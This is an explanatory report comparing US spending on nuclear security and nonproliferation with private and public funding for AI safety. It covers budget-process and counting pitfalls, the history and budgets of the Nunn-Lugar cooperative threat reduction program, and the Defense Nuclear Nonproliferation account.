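# Nuclear security and nonproliferation spending compared with AI safety funding

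## The two risks, the kinds of money spent on them, and how to count it

Nuclear risk reduction aims to make the use, theft or spread of nuclear weapons less likely. AI safety is research, policy work and testing meant to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The money comes from governments, international bodies, private donors and companies, in very different proportions for each field. The US government spends billions of dollars a year to keep nuclear weapons and materials from spreading, while private donors give tens of millions to reduce nuclear risk. Private donors give hundreds of millions a year to AI safety, and may pass a billion in 2026, while the government institutes that test AI models have budgets of tens of millions or less.

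### The two risks

A state that has nuclear weapons may use them, either on purpose or because its leaders misread an opponent. Terrorists may steal highly enriched uranium or plutonium, the materials that make a bomb possible. A state without nuclear weapons may build them. Treaties and crisis talks mostly aim to prevent use, guarding and removing material mostly aim to prevent theft, and inspections and export controls mostly aim to prevent more states from building weapons. Two nuclear budgets can therefore fund very different work.

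Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, listed five developments since 2015 that had raised the danger: Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of New START (the treaty that limited US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons), a possible war between the United States and China over Taiwan, Iran's progress toward enough material for a bomb, and North Korea's growing stockpile. All five concern states, whereas much of the US government's nonproliferation money goes to keeping nuclear material from terrorists and smugglers, so public and private nuclear spending are not simply interchangeable.

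AI could cause severe harm through misuse, such as when people use a capable model to break into computer networks or design a biological weapon. It could also cause severe harm through loss of control, when an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and people can no longer correct or stop it. Donors often fund a wider range of work. The GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin, for example, also supports work on concentration of power, international agreements and the gradual effects of AI on social behavior. The fund is listed in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of donors that the grantmaking platform Manifund keeps up to date.

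AI safety funding excludes general AI research and AI ethics, which can greatly lower a donor's total. For example, Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, has a broad AI portfolio that leans toward beneficial uses and faster progress. Only about $10 million of its 2025 giving went to AI safety.

### Who pays, and for what

National governments fund work that needs state power, access to foreign sites or large equipment. Most US nonproliferation money goes through the Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation (DNN) account of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency in the Department of Energy. *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* (Nikitin 2024) describes the account's programs. NNSA converts reactors from highly enriched to low-enriched uranium, gives other countries equipment and training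 against nuclear smuggling, reviews exports of sensitive technology, develops ways to detect foreign weapons production, and keeps scientific teams ready for an emergency. In Ukraine, it helped local partners secure and monitor 36 sites that held highly radioactive sources. NNSA's much larger Weapons Activities account pays for designing, producing and maintaining US warheads, and does not count as risk reduction.

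On the AI side, governments pay for institutes that test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They also pay for outside research. For example, the defense research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, working with CAISI, offer US universities awards of about $1.5 million through the AI Forge program for a year's work on subjects such as the control of AI systems.

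International bodies check whether states keep their nuclear commitments. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear sites, and the test-ban organization (CTBTO) runs a network of stations that detect nuclear explosions. AI has no comparable inspectorate. Member states fund the regular budgets of both agencies, so adding an agency's budget to its members' contributions counts the same money twice.

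Private donors to nuclear work mostly pay for people's time. Toma names research and analysis, public education and mobilization, and risk-taking, and argues that governments need an outside check when a single leader can start a nuclear war. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists twelve awards from the consortium, a group of foundations that pool their grants. The awards, none of which pays for fences or radiation detectors, include $680,000 to the Atlantic Council for new tools to manage crises and escalation, $600,000 to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study how to verify the Outer Space Treaty, and $473,500 to estimate China's nuclear program from open sources.

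AI safety donors pay for research and policy work too, but much of their money goes to building a field that barely existed a decade ago, through training courses, salaries for people changing careers, and new organizations. BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers, makes grants as small as $100. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy and the largest donor in the field, opened a call for founders in September 2026 with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million. The top of that range is more than four times Toma's estimate of all private philanthropic giving to nuclear issues in a year.

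Companies have different roles in the two fields. In the US nuclear complex, they are mainly contractors that the government pays to run laboratories and plants. AI companies build the systems that cause the concern, and they pay for safety work in their own laboratories and outside them. Nvidia, the chipmaker, has promised British researchers computing time that it values at $250 million over five years, and Mercor, an AI training-data company, has set aside $5 million for safety research.

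Some funding fits more than one category. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a fund of more than £27 million whose backers include the British government, private foundations, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit, so its grants are legally private philanthropy, but the money originates from a company because the foundation's wealth is a large stake in OpenAI.

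### How Congress makes a budget line

The US fiscal year (FY) runs from 1 October to 30 September and is numbered by the calendar year in which it ends, so FY2027 began on 1 October 2026. Agencies send their estimates to the President, who sends Congress a single proposal. The proposal matters as a statement of priorities, but legally it "is only a request to Congress" (Saturno 2023, *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process*).

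Congress then acts through two laws. An authorization act creates or continues a program, sets its terms, and may set a funding ceiling with the phrase "there is authorized to be appropriated". For a program like NNSA's, that phrase doesn't provide any money. The money comes from an appropriation act, which gives the agency budget authority, the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) term for a sum available for a specific purpose. If Congress has not passed the regular appropriation by 1 October, it can pass a continuing resolution, which typically keeps agencies at the previous year's funding level temporarily.

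After Congress appropriates money, an agency incurs an obligation, which is a binding commitment such as a signed contract. The payment that settles it is called an outlay and can come much later. Saturno explains that outlays in any year come partly from that year's appropriation and partly from authority that Congress gave earlier, in a mix that varies by program. The appropriation is the better measure of political priorities because it records what Congress chose in a particular year, while outlays combine choices from several years.

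The FY2027 budget shows how much figures can differ between stages of the budget process. The administration sent Congress its proposal on 3 April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *President's FY2027 Budget Request in Historical Context* (2026). The Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) reports that the armed services committees of both chambers backed the full $2.39 billion request for the Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation (DNN) account, while House appropriators offered $2.08 billion. Senate appropriators had not reported a bill by 14 July. Citing the $2.39 billion request as US nonproliferation spending for FY2027 would overstate the budget by some $300 million if the House figure became law. A request can also understate the budget. For FY2024, Congress gave the account more than the President had requested.

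An agency can request less money without planning to do less work. NNSA asked for less for its Global Material Security program in FY2027 partly because it was still using extra money that Congress had provided the year before. The programs included in an account can also change. Nikitin notes that NNSA's counterterrorism and emergency-response work was under Weapons Activities until the FY2016 request moved it into the nonproliferation account, so a chart of that account's total shows a rise that year due to the transfer rather than new money.

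### Counting rules

*Prices.* Dollar figures without a label are current dollars, which GAO, the Government Accountability Office, defines as amounts valued in the prices of the current year. Constant dollars restate sums from different years in the prices of one base year:

constant-dollar amount = current-dollar amount × (price index in the base year ÷ price index in the year of the money)

Suppose a government gives an inspection program $100 million every year while prices rise by 3 percent a year. After five years, the $100 million buys what $86 million bought at the start, and after ten years, what $74 million bought. The program has then lost about a quarter of its buying power, even though its budget was never cut. To buy as much as it did at the start, it would need $134 million a year by then.

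Three percent is a realistic inflation rate. CBO's *By the Numbers* (2026) puts consumer price inflation at 3.0 percent for 2025 and 2.8 percent for 2026, falling to 2.3 percent by 2028. Consumer price inflation is based on what urban households buy, but agencies buy other things. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Government consumption expenditures and gross investment* (2026) gives a price index for what the federal government buys, which was 133.2 in early 2026 against 100 in 2017. A federal program with the same current-dollar budget at both dates had lost about a quarter of its purchasing power, much as in the invented case. Inflation matters far less to comparisons within AI safety, where most of the funding dates from the last few years and has grown much faster than prices.

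*Promises and payments.* Private giving also has a gap between the money promised and the money paid. Candid, which compiles data on foundation grants, distinguishes in its *Grants data fact sheet* between the amount a funder authorizes and the amount it pays. A $5 million grant authorized in 2020 and paid over five years enters Candid's database as $5 million for 2020 and nothing for the next four years, although the recipient is still receiving money. Clerkin (2025) points out in *3 pitfalls to avoid when analyzing the dollars going to your cause* that no contract obliges a funder to keep a pledge. Candid's researchers either exclude pledges from their totals or analyze them separately.

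The gap between money announced and money awarded or paid out is large in both fields. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) reported that in April 2025 the nuclear consortium said it had $10.2 million to distribute over two years. Its first awards, nine months later, came to $5.44 million. Adding the two figures would almost certainly count the awards twice. As of September 2026, according to press figures that Manifund cites, the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programs and had disbursed nearly $200 million. The Navigation Fund, another foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. That money seems never to have arrived, and the promise is no longer on the fund's website.

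Multi-year sums need to be divided by the number of years to give an annual figure, but donors sometimes don't specify that number. The GTR fund's €50 million over "three to seven years" could mean anywhere from about €7 million to nearly €17 million a year. Gifts in kind, such as Nvidia's computing time, belong on a separate line from cash because the giver sets their value.

When one fund gives through another, both may report the grant, so a total can count the same dollar twice. For example, Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot, which makes grants of its own, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gives partly through Manifund. Candid prevents double counting by leaving out of its overall totals any grant to an organization that also appears as a grantmaker, but this also removes money that the recipient kept for its own staff and running expenses.

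Joint grants raise the same problem. Eleven of the nuclear consortium's twelve awards had more than one backer. Carnegie, Longview Philanthropy and PAX sapiens all supported a $491,000 project at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and if each reported the full sum, their reports would add up to nearly $1.5 million. Subject categories can also inflate a total. In Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group's *Peace and Security Funding Index* (2019), the three main categories for 2017 add up to $548.5 million, but the grants themselves came to $435.4 million, because a grant can be counted in several categories.

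Differences in timing also skew the comparison. Candid's US data for a given year take about two years to fill in, so good totals for private nuclear giving are always somewhat old, while many AI figures for 2026 are donors' own plans, which tend to overstate giving. Public lists, however, can understate giving by missing large grants: Coefficient's database omits a $160 million grant that Coefficient announced in July 2026. Errors of this size would not close the gap between the two fields, but they could often explain a change of 10 or 20 percent from one year to the next.

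### What the novelty explanation claims

According to the novelty explanation, attention and money go to risks that seem new, whatever their estimated size. This would fit the pattern in private giving well, since donors have gradually moved away from nuclear risk, which has been familiar since 1945, and toward AI risk, which few people discussed before the 2010s. "Estimated size" means the probability forecasters or experts give that a particular catastrophe will happen by a particular date. These estimates vary widely for both risks.

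A fair test needs a measure of novelty that does not depend on funding, such as the date when a risk entered wide public discussion or its share of press coverage over time. Otherwise a risk would count as new because it attracted funding, and no evidence could disprove the claim.

If the explanation is right, funding for a risk should fall as the risk becomes familiar, even if estimates of the danger hold steady or rise. When two risks are estimated to be similarly dangerous, the newer one should draw more money. Money might also return to an old risk when someone presents it in a new way. A possible example is the consortium's launch, when Carnegie's James McKeon told Axios that emerging technologies were complicating nuclear threats, though his claim may simply be true.

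Several findings would count against the idea that funding follows a risk's novelty rather than its danger. Funding for an old risk might stay high for decades, or rise and fall with estimates of the danger. It might jump after events that changed the actual danger, such as the collapse of a nuclear state, even if the risk was already familiar. Or it might depend on something unrelated to novelty or danger, such as how rich a few donors have become.

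The growth of AI safety funding does not by itself show that donors favor newer causes, because over the same years AI risk became prominent, AI systems became more capable and some of the donors became much richer. Better evidence comes from cases where novelty and danger would push funding in opposite directions. Toma described one in 2022, when the MacArthur Foundation, among the largest nuclear donors, was leaving the field just as the threat, in Toma's judgment, was growing. That fits the novelty explanation, but Toma was urging funders to give and offered no probability, and a single foundation may leave a field for its own reasons.

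The novelty explanation may also hold for some funders and not others. Congress votes on the nonproliferation account every year, and the agency that receives the money has staff, laboratories and contractors with reasons to defend it, but a foundation's board can decide to leave a field in one meeting. Decades of large appropriations against a familiar danger would be strong evidence against the novelty explanation for governments, but would not rule it out for foundations.

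## Cooperative threat reduction: US money to secure Soviet weapons, from 1991 to the present

Cooperative threat reduction is US-funded work with other governments to dismantle or secure their weapons of mass destruction. Congress started it in late 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, by letting the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of existing defense money on such work with Soviet weapons. Many people still call it Nunn-Lugar after its sponsors, Senators Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, and Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican. Private foundations had paid for research that the two senators used to win their colleagues' votes, so people often cite the program as an example of a few million dollars of philanthropy leading to billions in public spending.

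### From the coup to the law

In August 1991 Communist hardliners tried and failed to overthrow the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. The Soviet Union then had about 27,000 nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, according to Harahan's *With Courage and Persistence* (2014), the Pentagon's official history of the program. The 43rd Rocket Army, in Ukraine and Belarus, alone had more than 1,300 warheads, a larger force than the strategic arsenals of Britain, France and China combined.

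Nunn met Gorbachev in Moscow shortly after the coup and left worried about who would control these weapons. In the House, Les Aspin, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, proposed $1 billion in humanitarian aid. The two combined their ideas in an amendment to the annual defense bill that covered humanitarian aid, help with dismantling weapons, the conversion of arms factories, environmental cleanup and housing for discharged rocket officers. The White House gave it little support, and many members of Congress saw it as foreign aid. Nunn and Aspin withdrew it on 13 November.

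*Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis 2013), a review of the role of foundations published by Open Philanthropy, traces the research behind cooperative threat reduction to the 1980s. Carnegie Corporation of New York opened a grant program on avoiding nuclear war in 1983. The MacArthur Foundation made seven grants to the Brookings Institution between late 1984 and late 1989, the last of them worth $5 million over five years. With this support, researchers at Brookings, Harvard and Stanford developed an approach they called cooperative security, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would reduce and guard their arsenals jointly and openly. In 1991 Ashton Carter's team at Harvard used Carnegie money to write *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a study of how control over the weapons could fail if the Soviet state fell apart. Its main recommendation was a US program of assistance.

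On 19 November, six days after the first amendment failed, Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brought Carter and two other researchers to meet Nunn and Lugar. Carter presented the study, then stayed behind with the senators' aides to draft a bill. Two days later Carter repeated the briefing at a breakfast for 16 senators, some of whom had opposed the earlier amendment. The Senate passed the new amendment 86 to 8 in late November, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on 12 December.

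The accounts that Soskis collected disagree on details. Carter and William Perry, the Stanford researcher at the meeting, date the Senate vote to 28 November, while a National Defense University case study gives 25 November. Several accounts put the sum at $500 million, but the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* (2012) gives the amount in the law as $400 million. The Pentagon had to take all of it from other defense accounts.

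### How a dollar became a dismantled missile

The Pentagon could not spend anything in a former Soviet state until that state signed an "umbrella agreement", which set out legal protections for US personnel and customs rules for equipment. Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, signed Russia's in June 1992, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group. Mistrust, Russian secrecy, and disputes among US agencies over who should do what slowed the talks. The Pentagon spent little of the first $400 million in FY1992, and Congress had to extend the authority to use it.

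Next, the host government asked for specific help. According to Harahan, it was a founding principle of the program that the United States answered requests and did not impose projects. Russian leaders mostly wanted help with surplus missiles, bombers and submarines. After the attacks of September 2001, they also asked for help moving warheads by rail from missile bases and naval ports to central storage.

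The Pentagon then hired contractors and bought equipment. It supplied an incinerator to burn about 1,000 tons of rocket fuel in Belarus and paid for a plant to destroy SS-19 missiles in Ukraine, according to a 1990s article on DVIDS, the US military's media service. It also bought armored blankets ($3.1 million), emergency-response equipment ($29.2 million) and safer railcars for Russian warhead trains. By the 2000s the Pentagon was helping to move 1,000 to 1,500 warheads a year. For fiscal year 2011 it planned to spend $45 million to support about 48 trainloads, or a little under $1 million each. If those trains carried the usual 1,000 to 1,500 warheads in total, the cost was $30,000 to $45,000 per warhead.

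US officials checked the work. They confirmed, for example, that Russia had scrapped 38 old railcars that US money was replacing. They also asked for more information about the warhead trains, and the shipments stopped from November 2004 to May 2005 while the two governments argued about the request. GAO audited the program for Congress.

### What the program achieved

By about 2014, the program had deactivated more than 7,600 strategic warheads, destroyed more than 2,500 nuclear-capable missiles, and eliminated 1,187 missile launchers, 33 submarines and 155 bombers, according to Nunn and Lugar's foreword to Harahan's history. It had also neutralized more than 4,129 metric tons of chemical weapons.

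A deactivated warhead has been removed from its missile or bomber but not necessarily dismantled. The missile total includes anti-ship missiles as well as long-range weapons. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (2021), the Pentagon body that runs the program, counts 900 intercontinental missiles, about 700 submarine-launched ones and 900 anti-ship missiles. These add up to about 2,500, so anti-ship missiles probably made up over a third of the official total. Other warhead tallies are higher. The Commonwealth Club, a public-affairs forum in California, credits the program with eliminating more than 11,000 warheads but gives no breakdown to explain the difference.

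Some of these cuts would have happened without US money, because the START treaty already obliged the former Soviet states to reduce their strategic forces. The money sped up the cuts and made them possible in the poorest years. Its largest effect may have been to help persuade Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to give up the nuclear weapons on their soil, which the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, calls "proliferation in reverse". US assistance was one of several inducements, and the tallies don't measure how much it influenced those decisions.

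### The Pentagon's budget, 1992 to 2027

The figures below come from the Congressional Research Service, including its later report *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*, and from the Pentagon's latest budget documents. The last column gives them in approximate 2026 dollars, adjusted using the consumer price index.

| Fiscal year | Current dollars (millions) | 2026 dollars (millions) | Stage |
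|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 400 | 940 | Authorized transfer |
| 1996 | 300 | 630 | Authorized |
| 2000 | 475.5 | 910 | Authorized |
| 2011 | 522.5 | 770 | Authorized |
| 2014 | 581.5 | 810 | Budget |
| 2016 | 358.5 | 490 | Authorized |
| 2026 | 282.8 | 280 | Enacted |
| 2027 | 221.3 | 220 | Requested |

In current dollars the budget peaked in FY2014. After inflation, it never got back to where it started. The FY2026 budget buys about 70 percent less than the first year's money would have, and the Department of War's *Justification for Security Cooperation Program and Activity Funding* (2026) asks for a further cut of 22 percent in FY2027, citing the administration's wish for allies to carry more of the burden. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

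Presidents sometimes requested less money for the program for reasons other than waning support. In FY1996 the Pentagon transferred its work on securing nuclear material to the Department of Energy and its responsibility for a science center in Moscow to the State Department. The administration therefore requested less for the Pentagon's account, although total US spending on such work rose. The House also wanted to cut the program that year, to $200 million, but settled with the Senate on $300 million. President George W. Bush requested less for FY2007 and FY2008 mainly because a plant for destroying chemical weapons at Shchuch'ye in Russia was nearly finished. Congress gave the program $80 million more than he requested for FY2008.

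Congress authorized about $8.8 billion for the Pentagon's Cooperative Threat Reduction program from FY1992 to FY2012. Including the Energy and State departments, US spending on threat reduction in the former Soviet Union passed $13 billion.

### Objections, replies and audits

Opponents argued from the beginning that the money was foreign aid and would free the Soviet government to spend its own funds on new weapons. Joe Biden, then a senator, replied that the United States would be "assisting ourselves". William Perry, who later became Secretary of Defense, called the program "defense by other means".

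Whether US aid freed Russian money for other uses depends on what Moscow would have done without help. It did if Russia would have paid to scrap its old submarines anyway, but it freed very little if Russia would have left them to rust with their reactors and missiles aboard. In the 1990s the second case was closer to the truth. The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2015) reports that Russia at first lacked both the money and the political will to secure its weapons. The objection that aid freed Russian money became stronger as the Russian economy recovered. By then Congress had removed the spending that looked most like aid by banning, in the mid-1990s, the use of program money for environmental restoration and officers' housing.

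Another complaint was that the program achieved little. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in the 1990s that the urgent need had passed, that the program had become a Pentagon bureaucracy and that it had failed at its central purpose of destroying nuclear weapons. Defenders judged it by different goals. *The Nunn-Lugar program*, an article from the same decade subtitled "No time to pull the plug", describes a law meant to speed up existing arms control agreements, gather the weapons in Russia and keep them safe. Cato's criticism was fair for the early pace, since the first two years produced little besides agreements. The later totals for missiles and submarines rebut much of the complaint, though they don't show that Russia destroyed the warheads.

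The best-documented failing was poor access. GAO found that Russia would not say exactly how many warhead storage sites needed better security and would not let Americans in to design the improvements. The Pentagon bought 123 kilometers of fencing for these sites, but Russia's Ministry of Defense insisted on installing it and then made little progress. The Pentagon also bought and tested alarm and inventory systems, but could not install them because Americans were not allowed inside. An agreement in February 2003 opened some of the sites, more than a decade after the program began.

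George W. Bush's administration was skeptical at first and cut the program by nearly 10 percent in its first budget while it reviewed all such aid to Russia. The administration concluded that most of the programs worked well and were well managed. An internal review is weaker evidence than an audit, but the officials behind this one had been looking for savings.

### New threats, new countries and Russia's exit

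The program's purpose changed several times. In 1991 its supporters presented it as an emergency response to the collapse of a nuclear state. By the mid-1990s they described it as a way to keep weapons from terrorists, and after September 2001 almost everyone described it that way. The budget shifted accordingly. Between FY2002 and FY2004, money for eliminating strategic weapons in Russia fell from $133.4 million to $57.6 million, while money for preventing the spread of biological weapons rose from $17 million to $54.2 million. The chemical weapons plant at Shchuch'ye accounted for nearly 45 percent of the FY2004 request.

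Congress was slower to let the program work outside the former Soviet Union. The Senate's FY2003 defense bill allowed up to $50 million for work elsewhere, but the House refused. A year later the House accepted the same sum for short-term projects only, and in 2004 the Pentagon used it to help Albania destroy chemical weapons. Congress dropped the short-term limit in FY2008. By FY2016 the program could work in Africa, the Middle East, Southeast Asia, China, India and Pakistan, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Program Fiscal Year (FY) 2016 Budget Estimates*. Nearly 60 percent of that year's request was for work on biological threats, including disease surveillance and safer laboratories. That left roughly $145 million for nuclear, chemical and all other work, so the program's spending on nuclear threats had fallen much further than its totals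 in the table.

Russia ended its participation in stages. The umbrella agreement was due to expire in June 2013, and in mid-2012 the United States sent Moscow a draft extension on largely the same terms. In October 2012 Russian officials signaled that they would let the agreement lapse. Russia could now pay for much of the work itself, and its officials did not want US contractors at sensitive military sites, even if that meant losing the money. A narrower agreement took effect in June 2013, but the Russian Ministry of Defense did not take part, which ended US help with dismantling missiles and moving warheads. The Department of Energy expected to keep securing civilian nuclear sites with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. In late 2014, after Russia had seized Crimea, Moscow also refused further help with protecting its weapons-grade uranium and plutonium.

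The Pentagon's budget for the program fell by 37 percent in a single year, from $581.5 million in FY2014 to $365.1 million in FY2015. Much of the drop came from the end of the work in Russia, and some came from projects finished elsewhere, such as a border surveillance network in Jordan. Some members of Congress had wanted to stop the spending in Russia over Ukraine, but the final FY2015 law allowed it to continue. The spending there ended mainly because Russia no longer wanted the money, which had little to do with whether the danger still seemed new to Americans.

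### How much the foundations' money mattered

The strongest evidence that the foundations had influence is how quickly the Senate changed its position. A similar proposal had failed less than two weeks before the new one passed by 86 to 8, and senators had heard Carter's briefing in between. Nunn and Lugar called it the most abrupt change of Senate opinion they had seen. But in the same period, Lugar's support had also made the proposal bipartisan, and its sponsors had begun presenting it as a matter of US security and no longer mainly as aid.

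Soviet officials had also asked for help in person. In late October, Viktor Mikhailov, a deputy minister of atomic energy, told a group of senators that the country lacked the facilities and money to store and dismantle its weapons. Sara Kutchesfahani, who interviewed participants for a 2010 doctoral thesis, gives these visitors more credit than she gives the American researchers for the senators' sense of urgency, and Lugar once suggested much the same. Mikhailov's October appeal can't by itself explain why votes changed after Nunn and Aspin gave up, because it came about three weeks before they did, but Lugar heard from him again in mid-November.

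Nunn had wanted such a program since the summer, so the idea did not come from the researchers. The senators' aides were also already working on a similar plan when Carter arrived. Soskis concludes that a comparable law might have passed without the study, but almost certainly later, and that a delay could have been dangerous. The claim about danger is less certain than the rest, because the Pentagon spent so little in 1992 that a law passed the following spring might not have delayed the work by much, unless the talks on umbrella agreements had also started later.

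The foundations may have had more influence through people than through the study. Carnegie paid for Nunn, Lugar, Carter and Perry to visit Russia and Ukraine in March 1992, and the senators afterwards persuaded Congress to widen the program. Under Clinton, Perry rose to Secretary of Defense and Carter became the assistant secretary responsible for Nunn-Lugar. Spending, which had barely begun under Bush, rose sharply by the mid-1990s.

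Because of the foundations' grants, a finished study and people whom the senators already trusted were available in the few weeks when Congress was willing to act. The foundations had paid for research on US-Soviet security for eight years before the coup, but nothing like Nunn-Lugar came of it until the Soviet state began to fall apart. Comparing MacArthur's $5 million with the $8.8 billion that followed would overstate the return on the grant, because it leaves out Carnegie's money and everything else the foundations funded in those years, most of which led to no law.

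The sense of emergency had passed by 1993, but Congress continued to fund the program. In 2000, it authorized almost as much, adjusted for inflation, as it had in the program's first year.

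## The US Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation budget and the events that moved it

In FY1996, the Pentagon transferred work on securing nuclear material to the Department of Energy. NNSA, established in 2000, now runs that work and pays for most of it from the Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation (DNN) account. The account totals $2.37 billion in FY2026, more than eight times the Pentagon's cooperative threat reduction budget. Its yearly total is a poor measure of US efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons, because some of its largest swings came from a plutonium disposal program and a change in accounting.

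### What the account pays for

The account has four main nonproliferation programs. Material Management and Minimization converts reactors that run on highly enriched uranium and removes bomb material from civilian sites. By the end of FY2025 it had converted or confirmed the shutdown of 111 reactors and isotope plants, according to *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*, the Department of Energy's FY2027 budget justification for the account. Global Material Security protects nuclear and radioactive material abroad and in American hospitals and factories. It also trains and equips foreign police and border forces, which have seized dozens of radioactive sources and hundreds of kilograms of nuclear material.

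The Nonproliferation and Arms Control program supports IAEA inspections and expects to review about 10,000 US export license applications in FY2027. The research program is the largest, at $809 million in FY2026. It develops ways to detect foreign weapons production and supplies the satellite sensors that detect nuclear explosions.

Since FY2016 the account has also paid for counterterrorism and incident response, including the Nuclear Emergency Support Team. The team's scientists would look for a terrorist's bomb, help disable it, or measure contamination after an explosion.

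The table gives selected years in millions of dollars. "Core programs" leaves out counterterrorism, pensions, deductions for unspent balances and a $20 million biodefense program from FY2023. For plutonium disposal, it leaves out everything in FY2007 and FY2008 but only construction from FY2018 onward. The figures come from the National Nuclear Security Administration's *FY 2009 Budget Tables*, the Department of Energy's *FY 2021 Congressional Budget Justification* (2020), two editions of Nikitin's study of the account, and the FY2027 justification. The last two columns use the consumer price index to give approximate 2026 dollars.

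| Fiscal year | Account total | Plutonium disposal | Counterterrorism and response | Core programs | Total, 2026 dollars | Core, 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 1,824 | 470 | in Weapons Activities | 1,354 | 2,910 | 2,160 |
| 2008 | 1,658 | 66 | in Weapons Activities | 1,592 | 2,550 | 2,450 |
| 2018 | 2,048 | 335 | 282 | 1,390 | 2,700 | 1,830 |
| 2019 | 1,930 | 220 | 319 | 1,406 | 2,500 | 1,820 |
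| 2020 | 2,164 | 299 | 372 | 1,480 | 2,770 | 1,890 |
| 2023 | 2,490 | 72 | 470 | 1,996 | 2,700 | 2,170 |
| 2024 | 2,581 | 77 | 503 | 1,998 | 2,720 | 2,110 |
| 2025 | 2,396 | 40 | 531 | 1,825 | 2,460 | 1,870 |
| 2026 | 2,367 | 10 | 531 | 1,874 | 2,370 | 1,870 |
| 2027 (request) | 2,390 | 0 | 686 | 1,690 | 2,330 | 1,650 |

The FY2018 total is the sum before any deduction for unspent balances, so it may be slightly too high.

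### The plutonium plant and the 2016 transfer

Under a 1998 agreement, amended in 2010, the United States and Russia each promised to dispose of 34 metric tons of surplus weapons plutonium. The Department of Energy planned to use a plant in South Carolina to turn the American share into mixed-oxide fuel for power reactors. In *Statement of Jerald S. Paul*, Paul (2006) gave Congress NNSA's projections, in which plutonium disposal grew from $643 million in FY2008 to $738 million in FY2011, when it would take almost 40 percent of the account.

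Two years later, NNSA had cut its projection of FY2010 funding for the whole account from $1.83 billion to $1.08 billion. Plutonium disposal accounted for about 90 percent of that cut. The projection for all other programs fell by only 7 percent.

The total that Congress actually provided was similarly misleading. Between FY2007 and FY2008 it fell by 9 percent, or by 27 percent after subtracting $322 million in old balances that Congress took back, while funding for the core programs grew by 18 percent. The plutonium budget line fell from $470 million to $66 million, but the plant survived, and by 2012 the line had risen to $685 million, according to Mother Jones' *How Obama Learned to Love the Bomb* (2013).

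As the plant's estimated cost rose, the Obama administration proposed in its FY2017 budget to end the project. Congress later agreed, and the Department of Energy stopped construction in 2018. Nikitin still lists $220 million for nonproliferation construction in FY2019 and $299 million in FY2020, when the department planned instead to mix the plutonium with an inert material and bury it in New Mexico.

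In May 2025 President Trump halted most of this work too. NNSA now plans to offer some of the plutonium to industry as reactor fuel and keep some for defense. It is moving equipment from the disposal project to a plant that will make plutonium cores for warheads.

The transfer of counterterrorism and incident response into the nonproliferation budget in FY2016 distorted the total in the other direction, upward. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy & Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*, NNSA wanted a single appropriation for work to "prevent, counter, and respond to nuclear proliferation and terrorism". A forerunner of the program cost $159 million in FY2008, when it was part of Weapons Activities. The program added $282 million to the nonproliferation total in FY2018 and $531 million in FY2026.

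The core programs had about 25 percent less buying power in FY2018 than in FY2008. More than half of that decline came from two temporary items. One was a program to stop the production of weapons-grade plutonium, which received $180 million in FY2008 and which NNSA expected to finish by FY2011. The other was $50 million for an international nuclear fuel bank, which NNSA did not plan to fund again. The remaining decline is probably a little larger than it appears in the table, because some plutonium work stayed in the core programs after FY2018. That work came to $147 million in FY2026.

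### After September 2001

Two of the account's programs in the 2000s dealt most directly with nuclear theft. International Nuclear Materials Protection and Cooperation improved security at foreign sites, and the Global Threat Reduction Initiative removed or protected material at civilian ones. Their combined budget was still growing more than six years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, from $729 million in FY2007 to $818 million in FY2008.

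NNSA's tables begin in FY2007, so they give a minimum for how long the funding lasted but don't show how much it had risen since 2001. Some of the funding would have existed without the September 11 attacks, because the Department of Energy had been securing nuclear material in the former Soviet Union since the 1990s.

The Bush administration planned to cut funding for the two programs. It requested $649 million for FY2009 and projected $551 million for FY2010, a third less than in FY2008. Nothing in these plans suggests that officials thought the danger had fallen by a third. *Cutting Too Deep* (Bunn, Roth and Tobey, 2014) pointed out that Bush, and later Obama, called nuclear terrorism the greatest single threat to US security.

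### The nuclear security summits

In 2009 President Obama announced a four-year effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material worldwide. World leaders met at nuclear security summits in 2010, 2012, 2014 and 2016. The effort brought new money, at least to the Global Threat Reduction Initiative. In early 2008 the outgoing administration had projected $177 million for the initiative in FY2013. Obama's request for FY2014 was $424 million, more than twice that projection and, after inflation, about twice what the initiative had received in FY2008.

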